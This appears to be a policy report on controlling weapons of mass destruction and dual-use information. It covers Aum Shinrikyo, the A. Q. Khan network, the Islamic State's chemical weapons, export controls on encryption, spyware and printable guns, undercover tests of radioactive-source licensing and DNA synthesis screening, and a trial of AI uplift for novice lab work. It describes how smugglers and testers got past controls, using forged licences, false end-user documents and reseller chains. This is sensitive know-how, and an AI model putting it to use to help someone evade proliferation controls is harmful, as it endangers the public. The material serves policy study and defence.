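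Khan's customers were states, so his case is only partly about non-state actors. Pakistan's government said that he had acted without authority, which many outsiders doubt. An IAEA spokeswoman told RFE/RL that a terrorist group would be unlikely to want centrifuges, because using them takes a large industrial base and many scientists. She was more worried about weapon blueprints, which a group might combine with enriched uranium or plutonium from elsewhere.

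By the 1980s the main nuclear suppliers had agreed on guidelines for exports of enrichment equipment. The Khan network evaded them by dividing the work among countries. The Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology* describes how the network used false end-user documents to send sensitive parts to Dubai, Malaysia and South Africa, where export laws were weak, and then secretly moved them on. Investigators in Libya identified about half a dozen key workshops, according to Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia*. The IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, said a component might pass through four countries for design, manufacture, shipping and assembly before it reached a customer in a fifth.

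An official in one of those countries would see only part of the scheme, and sometimes the manufacturer might not have seen more. A Malaysian company made centrifuge parts, but the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that it was unclear whether the factory knew what they were for or simply followed the specifications. The parts travelled in a container labelled "building materials".

American intelligence had partly penetrated the network by 2000. On 4 October 2003, the freighter BBC China docked at the Italian port of Taranto after its German owner agreed to divert it, and officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. The seizure led investigators to Johannesburg. A raid there uncovered a system designed to operate 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*.

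Libya renounced its weapons programmes that December. According to *AQ Khan Redux*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, the seizure helped because it let the United States and Britain show Libya how much they knew without revealing all their sources. But Libya had been in secret talks with both governments since March and wanted an end to American sanctions, so the seizure was probably not the only cause.

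Libya's disclosures showed Khan's role in its programme. In September 2003, the CIA's director had already confronted Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, with details of Khan's activities, and a call from the US secretary of state in January 2004 signalled the end of Khan's career, as a speaker told the Carnegie Council (2006). Khan confessed on television in February. Musharraf pardoned him, and he spent about five years under house arrest.

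Few others in the network received harsher punishment. Pakistan questioned around twenty people and prosecuted none of them. By an early count, prosecutors in eight countries had charged about fifteen people, and sentences in the completed trials ranged from fines to seven years in prison. Malaysia held B. S. A. Tahir, one of the chief organisers, for about four years without trial. A German court sentenced the engineer Gotthard Lerch to five years, but the Arms Control Association expected him to serve little or no more time because his detention since 2004 counted towards the sentence.

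Secrecy made prosecution harder, because intelligence agencies want to protect informants while a court needs evidence that the defence can examine. When offences are spread over several countries, each prosecutor also has only part of the case. It is also difficult to prove that an engineer who made a pipe or valve knew where it would go.

Such penalties are a weak deterrent. If a broker expects to lose about as much from a conviction as he would gain from the deal, the authorities would have to catch half of all such deals to deter him. They took more than fifteen years to break up this network. By then Iran had the drawings, and raiding workshops could not get them back.

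### Interdiction and its legal limits

The Proliferation Security Initiative, which President George W. Bush announced in May 2003, is an arrangement among governments to interdict, or stop in transit, shipments of weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related materials. It was partly a response to an embarrassing failure in December 2002. A Spanish warship, acting on an American tip, stopped the So San, which was carrying 15 North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen. The Congressional Research Service (2008) explains that the boarding was lawful because North Korea's registry contained no ship of that name. But the crews found no legal basis for seizing the missiles, which Yemen said it had bought, and had to let the ship go.

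Under the law of the sea, only the state where a ship is registered normally has authority over it on the high seas. A foreign navy may board only if that state consents, if the ship has no nationality, or in a few other cases such as piracy. A country has much more power over a ship in its own port, where its customs and export laws apply.

The initiative does not change these rules, because it creates no new legal framework and relies on existing national authority and international law (Nikitin 2018, *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)*). Its members agree to share information, to search ships under their own flags and to consider letting other states search them. Eleven states joined at first, and more than 100 have since endorsed its principles, but China and Pakistan have stayed out. The Congressional Research Service notes that the initiative has no secretariat or budget of its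 own.

The United States has tried to speed up consent to board ships through agreements with countries that register many of them, such as Panama and Liberia. Some of these agreements treat a lack of reply within a few hours as permission. A 2005 protocol to the main treaty on crimes at sea made it an offence to transport these weapons by ship in many circumstances. The protocol also sets out a boarding procedure, which still requires the flag state's consent.

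RUSI's *The nuclear black market* calls the interdiction of the ship BBC China the Proliferation Security Initiative's first major success and counts 11 interdictions by mid-2005. Others dispute that the initiative had much to do with the BBC China. The ship's owner cooperated and Italian law applied in the port, so Germany and Italy might have done the same without the initiative. The count of 11 is also hard to check because governments seldom publicise such operations.

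Interdiction and the Khan case both shaped Resolution 1540. Bush asked the Security Council for a resolution against proliferation in September 2003, before the BBC China seizure, so the Khan case was not the original reason for the resolution. But Khan confessed while governments were negotiating the text, which made the danger of private suppliers much harder to dismiss. The resolution's duties on brokering, trans-shipment and re-export match the methods his network had used. It did not, however, give navies the power they had lacked in the So San case.

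Laws in the network's trading hubs changed slowly. The United Arab Emirates adopted an export control law in 2007 and Malaysia in 2010, three and six years after the Council required such controls.

### The Islamic State's chemical weapons

By conquering territory, the Islamic State avoided most of the sellers and officials that Aum and Khan had to get past. In June 2014 it captured Mosul, Iraq's second city, including a university that had laboratories, equipment, chemicals and scientific staff. Iraq had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2009, but it could not guard the dangerous materials in Mosul because its army had fled and its inspectors and police could not enter the city.

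UNITAD's *ISIL (Da'esh) Chemical and Biological Weapons Program in Iraq* summarises the findings of a UN investigative team. Scientific experts working for ISIL developed at least eight toxic substances and turned two of them into weapons. They tested some on prisoners. ISIL's top leaders authorised chemical attacks and offered money to the units that carried them out. On 8 March 2016, ISIL fired at least 27 rockets containing sulphur mustard at Taza Khurmatu, a Shia Turkmen town. The attack killed two children, and thousands of residents sought treatment. ISIL may have used chemical weapons in Iraq at least 12 more times.

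Hart's *Allegations of use of chemical weapons in Iraq* cites a different count, an estimate by the analysis company IHS of at least 19 uses between 2014 and late 2016. It also describes a field investigation that documented the group's imports of chemicals for conventional explosives, none of them specific to standard chemical warfare agents. Border controls therefore mattered for the group's bombs, but the investigation found no sign that it had to smuggle in the special ingredients that chemical export controls focus on. Chlorine, for instance, is a common industrial chemical that waterworks use.

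The group gained some of the tacit knowledge that Aum's biologists had lacked from captured laboratories and staff. It still turned only two of its eight substances into weapons. UNITAD found that the group had at least explored anthrax, but did not find that it had produced an anthrax weapon. This may be because the work was difficult, but the group was also under attack for most of the time.

Military force did the most to end the programme. An American-led air strike killed one of its chemical weapons specialists in January 2015, special forces captured another in 2016, and aircraft bombed suspected production sites. Iraqi forces retook Mosul in July 2017. Ordinary law enforcement may have helped outside the group's territory, since UNITAD reports that the authorities may have stopped four attempted chemical attacks in Baghdad in the summer of 2016.

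Investigators worked mostly after the danger had passed. In 2016 a joint UN-OPCW team blamed ISIL for a mustard attack on the Syrian town of Marea in August 2015. The OPCW's own investigators did not blame ISIL for a September 2015 attack on the town until February 2024, according to *OPCW Probe Implicates ISIL in 2015 Chemical Attack on Syria* (2024). UNITAD gave Iraq's judiciary a confidential report in October 2023. UNITAD's head told the Security Council that the team would have to leave some work unfinished when its mandate ended in September 2024, according to Global Issues' *Iraq* (2023). Prosecutions for chemical weapons use remained rare, according to UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use*.

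### The three cases compared

In the table, "absent" means the tool did not reach the group, and "bypassed" means the group evaded it. "Delayed" means the tool took effect only after years of activity or after an attack, and "decisive" means it did the most to end the effort.

| Tool | Aum Shinrikyo | Khan network | Islamic State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties and inspections | Absent before the attack | Bypassed: Iran and Libya hid their work from the IAEA | Absent in the territory it held |
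| Supply controls | Bypassed through its own companies and local buyers | Bypassed through hubs with weak laws | Bypassed by seizing stock |
| Sanctions | Absent | Delayed: helped to persuade Libya | Bypassed with oil, taxes and captured cash |
| Criminal law and policing | Delayed, then decisive | Delayed, with mild sentences | Absent where it governed |
| Intelligence and interdiction | Absent | Delayed, then decisive | Delayed: helped to find specialists and sites |
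| Military force | Absent | Absent | Decisive |

All three groups bypassed supply controls, but the controls still had some value because evading them can leave evidence, which is useful if somebody collects it. Aum had to send buyers across Australia for chemicals it had lost at the airport, and Zygo's call gave the American authorities a warning they could have followed up. Khan needed a chain of companies in several countries, which meant more people who might talk and more shipments that spies might notice.

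Australian customs, American suppliers and Japanese police each saw something odd about Aum before the subway attack, but nobody put their observations together. The Senate inquiry found that no American enforcement or intelligence agency had regarded the sect as dangerous before the attack. Resolution 1540 requires states to have controls, but it doesn't oblige a customs office to tell a foreign police force about a strange order.

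### Known cases and groups that never tried

These three groups are unrepresentative because of how they became known. Aum attacked a subway, the Islamic State governed openly, and spies penetrated Khan's network before one of its customers confessed. The known cases therefore overrepresent groups with unusual wealth and ambition. They also show several controls failing in succession, because a group that an early control stopped would rarely have become famous.

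A small group might find the same controls much harder to get past, since it could not buy a farm or capture a university, but it might also attract less attention than Aum did. The cases cannot show which difference matters more.

Reader, in *Globally Aum*, considers Aum's global impact greater than that of any other modern Japanese religious movement, mainly because of its influence on strategy and policy. After the attack, several prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with such weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisits these forecasts about 25 years after Aum was active. Terrorists have used chemical weapons since, but attacks on the predicted scale have not happened.

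A simple explanation is that most violent groups never tried. Guns and explosives are familiar and reliable, and a group that depends on public sympathy may not want to be known for poison gas. Even the Islamic State killed far more people with conventional weapons. It fired at least 27 mustard rockets at Taza Khurmatu in 2016, killing two children, while one of its truck bombs killed more than 300 people in Baghdad that July.

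Data on actual attacks fit both this explanation and the view that controls work. Ahmed cites a study in which nerve agents accounted for 9.3% of chemical terrorism incidents before 2001 and 1.2% afterwards, while choking agents such as chlorine rose from 7% to 48.1%. Groups may have moved away from nerve agents because governments controlled the ingredients more tightly, or because chlorine was easier to get all along. A surge in chlorine attacks would also lower the nerve-agent share, but total incidents would have had to grow nearly eightfold for the number involving nerve agents to stay the same.

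Lack of interest and effective controls can both help explain why few violent groups attack with chemical weapons. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 violent groups have no interest in these weapons, and that controls stop nine of the ten that want them. Lack of interest then accounts for 990 of the 999 groups that never attack with them, but without the controls there would be ten attackers instead of one. A low number of attempts therefore does not show that the controls are unnecessary.

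A group's interest in a weapon may depend on how difficult it is to obtain, since the time an attempt takes can deter even people who do not fear prison. If so, their restraint is partly due to the controls and the skill required. Controlled trials can test whether an AI model supplies the missing skill, but they cannot measure how many groups would change their plans because of it.

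## Earlier attempts to control information that can be copied

Aum Shinrikyo and the Khan network needed chemicals and machine parts that officials could seize. Governments have also applied export law to files, in disputes over encryption programs, software for breaking into computers, and designs for printable guns. Law can act when someone first releases a file, when others copy it, when a company sells it, and when somebody uses it to do harm.

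### Encryption as a munition

Encryption turns a message into unreadable text that only someone with the right key can restore. It protects bank transfers and private email, but it can also hide the messages of foreign armies and terrorists. The US State Department therefore classed encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it.

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that gave anyone with a home computer strong encryption, and copies soon spread abroad. The FBI investigated him from 1993 to 1996 for exporting munitions without a licence, according to *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014). Prosecutors never charged him, and a conviction would not have brought the copies back from abroad. The export rules covered source code on a floppy disk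 but not the same code on paper, so PGP's supporters exported the program as printed books, which volunteers in Europe scanned back into working software.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to expose a different gap in the rules, which controlled encryption programs but not hash functions. A hash function turns an input into a short code that is hard to reverse. His program, Snuffle, showed how to build an encryption system around almost any hash function. It took up fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything until someone added a hash function. The State Department told him he would need a licence to publish the code, an English description of it, and his academic paper, though it later dropped the requirement for the paper.

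Bernstein sued. In December 1996, while his suit was under way, President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department. Its new rules still treated posting such code online as an export unless the author took precautions to keep foreigners from downloading it. The Ninth Circuit found these rules unconstitutional by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999). Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, could delay indefinitely by referring an application to the President, and did not have to defend a refusal in court. The government argued that source code was different from a recipe or blueprint because it could direct a computer. The majority replied that programmers also write source code for people to read, and that its practical function did not remove its protection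 as speech. The court did not decide whether object code, the version that a machine runs, has the same protection.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court soon withdrew its decision so that it could rehear the case, then sent the case back to the lower court in April 2000 because the government had relaxed the rules. That month, another appeals court held that source code is protected speech, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful. The litigation probably made the controls harder to defend, as did complaints from American software companies that they were losing foreign customers, though it is hard to say which mattered more.

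The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let people post open-source encryption code online after emailing officials its web address. Posting it where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly exporting it to a banned country. Companies could sell most encryption products to private customers abroad after a technical review. In October, the Bureau of Export Administration (2000) extended the looser rules to object code distributed for free. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2002), the same agency under a new name, let companies export stronger mass-market products to most countries after a 30-day review.

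The controls had their main effect on commercial sales. American companies had commonly sold foreign customers weaker encryption with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys. A code-breaking machine built in 1998 for less than $250,000 tested about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every key would take 12 seconds for 40-bit keys, nine days for 56-bit keys, and far longer than the age of the universe for 128-bit keys.

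For some years, intelligence agencies could therefore intercept ordinary foreign users' messages more easily, but a terrorist who had heard of PGP could avoid the weak products. The controls also harmed everyone else's security long afterwards. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys, which the software still supported. At the final stage, the police could still prosecute a smuggler who encrypted messages, but they had to prove the smuggling from other evidence.

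### Why published information is usually exempt

Bernstein would not have had this dispute over most other kinds of software, because American export rules generally exclude software and technology that anyone can obtain, along with the results of fundamental research. Encryption was an exception. Hecker points out in *Analysis of Proposed Changes to U.S. Encryption Export Regulations* that the government could have relaxed the rules by applying the general exclusion to encryption too, but instead created a special licence exception and kept the duty to notify.

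A practical reason for the exclusion is that requiring a licence for something anyone can download burdens honest exporters without keeping it from anybody. Visual Compliance's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software and Other Specified Publicly Available Encryption* quotes the Bureau of Industry and Security giving this reason when it finally removed much published encryption software from its rules.

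The exclusion also protects research. American rules can treat a conversation with a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export, so without the exclusion a professor might need a licence to teach a seminar. Free speech is another reason for the exclusion, because American courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people ask permission before they publish. National security can justify such a rule, but under the test that the Ninth Circuit cites, the government must prove that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", which it did not try to prove about Snuffle.

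It is less clear who may first make information public. The State Department has argued that its own exclusion covers only information already in the public domain, and that a person needs approval to put technical data there. On that reading, the exclusion protects people who repeat the information but not the person who first publishes it.

### Software for breaking into computers

The next attempt targeted companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control tools for "intrusion software", which they defined as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that either extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside. They controlled the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They exempted the software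 itself because researchers need to exchange samples of it.

Bratus and colleagues objected that the definition described ordinary programming techniques, not harmful ones. Microsoft's Detours library, for example, intercepts a running program and changes what it does. Attackers use this technique, but so do engineers repairing a flaw without shutting a system down. An early personal firewall for Windows installed itself in a similar way. The controls also covered tools that automatically generate attacks, which researchers use to decide which flaws to fix first. Bratus and colleagues proposed a definition based on secretly sending a user's data elsewhere, because spyware that doesn't do this is of little use to its operator.

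Their fears seemed justified when the United States published its draft rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). It would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, and it covered proprietary research on software flaws and products that companies use to test their own networks. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* reports that security firms such as Symantec and FireEye complained that the rule would also cover their protective products. The government received almost 300 comments and withdrew the proposal. By then, all the other members had put the controls into national law, according to an opinion article in The Hill by a participant in the later talks.

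The members agreed on narrower wording in December 2017. It focused on tools for commanding and controlling intrusion software and exempted technology exchanged to report a flaw or respond to an attack. The United States adopted this version through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), eight years after the original agreement. The American rule still does not cover published software, and it allows exports to most destinations without an individual licence unless the seller knows or has reason to know that the buyer will break into systems without permission.

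Governments have since had some influence over sales, but the evidence for this is limited. SIPRI (2025) counts five categories of spyware and surveillance tools that Wassenaar and the EU have added to their lists since 2012. According to the European Commission, EU members received 320 applications to export such items in 2024, granted 293 and refused 13, or about 4%. The refusal rate may be low because sellers do not apply for the worst customers, or because officials approve nearly everyone. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that only 18 of the applications were for intrusion software and that most of the rest were for equipment to intercept telecommunications.

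Human Rights Watch asked all 27 EU governments for their surveillance export records, and about half replied. At least six of these had licensed surveillance tools to more than two dozen governments with documented human rights concerns, according to Inside Telecom's *EU Failing to Curb Surveillance Exports to Rights-Abusing Regimes, Report Warns*. Outsiders cannot tell from the EU's public figures which technology went to which country, because the Commission has member states report the two separately. The Commission told Human Rights Watch that combined figures might breach commercial confidentiality, Quartz (2026) reports.

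Some companies never apply for a licence in their own name. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026) investigates the resellers and brokers in this market. According to Tech Policy Press' *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation*, its examples include a reseller that the Israeli company Quadream set up in 2017 partly to get around EU export controls. In 2021 Bangladesh bought spyware in a deal that involved a reseller for the spyware's maker and a Swiss broker operating from the British Virgin Islands. Khan had hidden his customers in much the same way, but he also had to ship physical goods.

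Sanctions have not ended the spyware trade either. The United States put the maker of the Candiru spyware on a trade blacklist in 2021. Dark Reading's *Commercial Spyware Use Roars Back Despite Sanctions* reports that the company changed its name four times in nine years. The Record's *US investors in spyware tripled in 2024* reports that an American firm later invested in the company, which the blacklist does not prohibit because it restricts only exports. Prosecution has had clearer results in at least one case. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence, a year after the company became insolvent.

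After hackers published the internal files of the Italian spyware vendor Hacking Team in 2015, export controls could do nothing about the copies. Criminals were using attack code from the leak within days. The customers who use spyware harmfully are often governments, which are unlikely to prosecute themselves. Companies whose services they attack can sue the vendor. WhatsApp sued NSO Group and won a jury award of about $168 million in 2025. A judge later cut the award to about $4 million but also barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp.

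### Printable guns

Defense Distributed, an American group that promotes access to weapons, began posting files for gun parts in 2012. It later added files for the Liberator, a single-shot, 3D-printable plastic pistol. In May 2013 the State Department wrote that the group might have exported weapons data without approval and asked it to remove the files. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the files hundreds of thousands of times, and copies remained available on sites such as The Pirate Bay.

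The takedown had more effect on unpublished files. Defense Distributed posted no new ones while it sought approval, which it still had not received by 2016. The State Department had taken nearly two years to rule on the files the group had removed, and the group sued. In the Fifth Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016), the majority refused to suspend the rules while the case continued. It reasoned that a wrongful refusal would restrict the group's speech only temporarily, whereas any files the group posted in the meantime would stay online "essentially forever". The court did not decide whether the files were speech. Judge Jones dissented, arguing that the government had shown no immediate danger and had never before acted against files posted online in nearly forty years of such controls.

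In 2018 the government agreed in a settlement to let the group publish, but several states sued and a federal judge blocked the release. The Commerce Department took over the controls in 2020. Published information is usually exempt, but the department still requires a licence to post a file that a printer can turn directly into a gun. Such a rule can restrain an organisation with a known address, but it did not stop an anonymous designer from releasing the FGC-9 in 2020, a semi-automatic gun meant for people in countries where factory-made gun parts are hard to buy.

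After copies of a gun's design have spread, police can still act against the gun. In 2014 a Japanese court sentenced Yoshitomo Imura to two years in prison for making printed guns, although he had shot no one. When the Fifth Circuit ruled, Americans could generally make a gun for their own use but could not legally transfer one without a serial number, and a convicted felon may not possess any gun. Police can enforce these laws because a printed gun is an object they can find and its owner still needs ammunition, but they need a tip or a search.

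### How well the cases fit AI models

The three cases suggest that officials have most influence over identifiable businesses that want to sell, and very little over copies once a file is public. But the cases may make control of the first release look more hopeless than it is, because Zimmermann, Bernstein and Defense Distributed all wanted to publish. A file whose owner kept it secret would not have led to a famous dispute. Governments have kept many details of nuclear weapon design secret for decades because few people hold them and those people have security clearances. Outsiders can still work some of them out. In 1979 the United States won a court order against a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

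Like the weapons laboratory, a company that sells access to a hosted model has its own reasons to keep the weights secret, so export law would reinforce what it already wants. A developer that prefers to publish is closer to Zimmermann. But he could write PGP at home, whereas training an advanced model takes costly hardware and a large staff, so a government can usually identify the developers and set conditions before the release. Fine-tuning a published model takes much less, and many more people can do it.

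The size of a weights file makes little difference to copying. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which would fill several hundred million pages if printed out like PGP but can be transferred in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. The hardware needed to run the model matters more. Anyone with a copy of PGP could use it immediately, but running a very large model requires owning or renting expensive chips, which gives a chip seller or cloud company a chance to check the customer. A small model that runs on a laptop provides no such chance, so it closely resembles the older cases.

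The legal precedents fit model weights less neatly. Bernstein won because people read source code to understand an idea, and nobody reads a trillion numbers that way. Researchers do study weights, though, and a court might still protect their publication. A government might also meet the national security test more easily for a model that demonstrably helps people make a pathogen than for Snuffle. For now, the general exclusion favours open-weight models, and a short-lived American control on model weights in 2025 did not cover published weights.

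Defining the controlled item would be harder than it was for intrusion software, because a general-purpose model has no single function to describe. A definition based on an ability such as finding software flaws would cover the models that defenders need most. The 2017 exemptions avoided this problem for intrusion software because they depended on the purpose of an exchange. The operator of a hosted model could try to assess its users' purposes in the same way, but a developer that publishes weights never learns what people want them for.

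Delay may also be more useful for some AI models than it was for encryption, where it mainly left ordinary users with weaker protection. If a developer holds back a model that is good at finding software flaws, software companies can use the time to fix them, provided they have access to that model or a similar one. A control without an exemption for defenders would waste much of that time, and the Wassenaar members took four years to agree on their exemption.

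## Undercover purchases and controlled trials

Investigators can pose as buyers who should not have dangerous materials to test whether supply controls stop them. They know the total number of attempts, which the authorities in a smuggling case do not. To test whether AI makes up for a lack of laboratory skill, researchers can give some beginners an AI model and others only the internet.

### Radioactive material

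Hospitals and builders use radioactive sources that a terrorist could put in a dirty bomb. In the United States, buyers need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from a state that has taken over licensing from it. An international scale ranks quantities from category 1, the most dangerous, to category 5. Category 3 starts at an amount large enough to injure someone permanently, category 2 at ten times the first amount, and category 1 at a thousand times the first amount.

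The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has reported three undercover tests of this system. *Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007) describes the first, in which investigators registered two companies that existed only on paper. One applied to the NRC, which granted a licence in about four weeks without a site visit. The investigators altered the licence, and two suppliers agreed to ship machines that together held a category 3 quantity. One supplier offered twice as many machines as requested, with a volume discount. The other company applied to a state agency, but the investigators withdrew the application after the examiner said she would visit the office before granting a licence.

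The NRC suspended its licensing programme on 1 June 2007. Eleven days later it issued guidance that generally requires a visit or a face-to-face meeting before a new licence is granted, according to follow-up notes in GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007). But the NRC disputed the danger of the bomb that GAO had described, comparing its radiation to that of a CAT scan (NRC 2007).

GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports a second test, with three fictitious companies. Investigators rented an empty space for each and did nothing to make it look like a working business. Officials who visited two of the sites refused a licence. At the third, the official accepted the investigators' assurances without examining key parts of the business. That company got its licence, and sellers agreed to supply it with amounts that added up to category 2. The visits introduced after 2007 therefore worked only when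 the visitor questioned the applicant closely. The NRC responded with more training, and in 2019 it updated its guidance to require officials to visit all unknown applicants and ask about their security.

For the third test, the investigators forged licences to bypass the licensing offices. Two American vendors shipped category 3 quantities, and the investigators refused the deliveries so that the material was sent back (GAO, *Preventing a Dirty Bomb*, 2022). A foreign vendor contacted the state regulator to check the licence, although no American rule required it to. The regulator recognised the forgery and told the FBI, and the investigators abandoned the purchase. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* counts two of the three orders as successful. GAO treats the foreign order as part of a separate test of customs checks, which it never completed.

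The American vendors broke no rule by relying on a copy of the licence. Sellers of category 1 and 2 quantities must verify a licence with the regulator or through an online system, but GAO did not try to buy those quantities. The test therefore shows what can happen without mandatory verification, but not how well mandatory verification works.

NRC staff drafted a rule to extend verification to category 3 sources, but the commissioners split two to two in March 2024 and the NRC dropped the rule the following month (Federal Register (2024)). The commissioners had split the same way in 2009 over tracking category 3 sources. GAO found that the NRC had taken no further action on verification by March 2026. The NRC had also postponed work on features that would make licences harder to forge, and now expects to finish it in early 2027. NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection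 of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) proposes changes to the security rules for these larger sources, of which the country has about 80,000.

The two agencies disagree partly because they count different harms. The NRC considers prompt deaths and immediate health effects from radiation, which are unlikely even with much more than a category 3 quantity. GAO also counts the costs of evacuation and cleanup. A 2019 accident at the University of Washington involved less than a category 3 quantity of caesium and led to $156 million in cleanup and other costs. A phone call before each sale seems a small burden compared with the risk of damage on that scale.

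GAO's sample of two orders is too small to give a failure rate. If only half of American vendors would accept a forged licence, both orders would still succeed a quarter of the time. Customs officials ran a larger programme of 144 covert operations at 86 locations between 2006 and 2013. GAO reports that officials' success in stopping smuggled nuclear and radiological material varied by type of facility.

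The foreign vendor's phone call stopped the sale and also brought in the FBI. A vendor that only declines an odd order leaves the group free to try another vendor. If a third of vendors checked licences and reported forgeries, a group that needed three purchases would complete them all only about 30% of the time.

### Screening DNA orders

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends. Screening these orders is a supply control with two parts. Software compares the sequence with the genes of known pathogens and toxins, and staff verify who the buyer is. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) explains that American guidance from 2010 recommends a follow-up when the closest match is unique to an organism or toxin on a government list. The company then asks whether the customer has authority to use the sequence and what they intend to use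 it for.

The follow-up takes expert time, and many matches turn out to be harmless. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes a 2009 dispute over this cost. One industry group wanted human experts to assess the matches. Two of the largest manufacturers proposed an automated comparison with a preselected list of worrying sequences, which they would keep updated. This was faster and cheaper but less thorough, and they withdrew the idea after criticism. As DNA has become cheaper, companies have had less revenue per order to pay for such checks, so a company that checks carefully can lose business to one that doesn't.

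In *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, Esvelt (2024) told a US Senate committee about a test of DNA suppliers' sequence and customer checks. With the FBI's approval, his team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered DNA of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six shipped it, although the customer had no connection to influenza research. The American Council on Science and Health reports that 12 of the 13 suppliers in the industry's main trade group shipped it, and that one firm asked for proof of biosafety approval.

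In the suppliers' defence, they had broken no law, and their trade group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, had asked Congress for regulation. Esvelt acknowledged that no authority tells suppliers which researchers and projects are legitimate. In an earlier test, in 2006, a *Guardian* reporter ordered a short piece of smallpox DNA that scientists had helped to make as harmless as possible. Some biosecurity specialists objected to that test, pointing out that buying DNA is only the first step in a complicated process and that there are other ways to get a pathogen.

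The test covered 38 suppliers, so its result is much firmer than GAO's. If they were a random sample, the share of all suppliers that would ship such an order would probably be between 82% and 99%. Esvelt has a stake in the debate because he helped found SecureDNA, which offers screening software. The test measured only whether suppliers noticed a suspicious order, not whether the recipient could have made a virus or whether a buyer who feared arrest would have dared to order from so many companies.

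A supplier also sees only its own orders. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed a clearinghouse that would look for related orders at other suppliers and contact the police about suspicious ones. Confidentiality makes this difficult, because a sequence may reveal a customer's unpublished research.

### Screening law in late 2026

The United States has binding rules on parts of this trade, but apparently no general duty to screen. A 2004 law punishes unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus with 25 years to life in prison. The law defines that virus to include any virus with more than 85% of the smallpox gene sequence, which arguably covers the one used in the vaccine. Suppliers worried that filling an innocent order might be a serious crime, and a federal advisory board recommended repealing the law. Export rules cover some genetic material sent abroad. The rules on possessing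 dangerous pathogens apply to whole genomes but not to shorter sequences of concern, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*.

For most domestic orders, the government has relied on voluntary guidance, first issued in 2010 and revised in 2023. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI went further and tied federal research funding to the use of suppliers that screen. President Trump's May 2025 executive order reversed this course and called for a replacement. In June 2026, Epstein and colleagues still described the way forward as uncertain. Major companies continue to screen voluntarily, according to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), and the trade group's members account for most of the world's capacity.

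A funding condition can put commercial pressure on suppliers, since universities are important customers. But it does not directly bind a terrorist group that spends its own money, and such a group needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. A legal duty to screen would also protect careful companies from being undercut by domestic rivals that don't. The Foundation for American Innovation's open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* asks legislators for such a duty, covering both DNA orders and the equipment for making DNA. The equipment matters because a laboratory with its own synthesis machine doesn't have to order DNA.

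The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening mandatory in the EU, but it does not appear to have become law. The United Kingdom published screening guidance in October 2024, which appears to remain voluntary. Even if all three jurisdictions made screening mandatory, a buyer could look for a supplier elsewhere, unless the law also covered imports.

### Does AI supply the missing skill?

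A group that gets its materials past these controls still has to use them correctly. The best direct evidence on whether AI helps with this comes from a randomised trial that Hong and co-authors published in February 2026. They assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. The novices then did five physical laboratory tasks that together model part of the process of making a virus. Random assignment makes it unlikely that a difference in talent between the groups explains any difference in their results.

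Only four of the 77 novices with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) finished the core sequence of tasks. Chance could easily produce a difference this small, but the trial could also easily have missed a real benefit. If 6.6% of novices finish without AI, a trial with groups of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if AI raises the rate to about 22%.

Results on individual tasks were more favourable to AI. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, including cell culture, where 69% succeeded against 55% of the internet group. After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model, which estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate decrease in success to a large increase.

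Even a factor of 1.4 could matter if it applied to every step of a long process. In the earlier example of a five-step chemical attack, it would raise the chance of passing each step from 50% to 70%, and the chance of completing all five from about 3% to 17%. The trial's completion rates showed no comparable increase. The true effect may be smaller, or the same few people may have succeeded at every step with or without AI.

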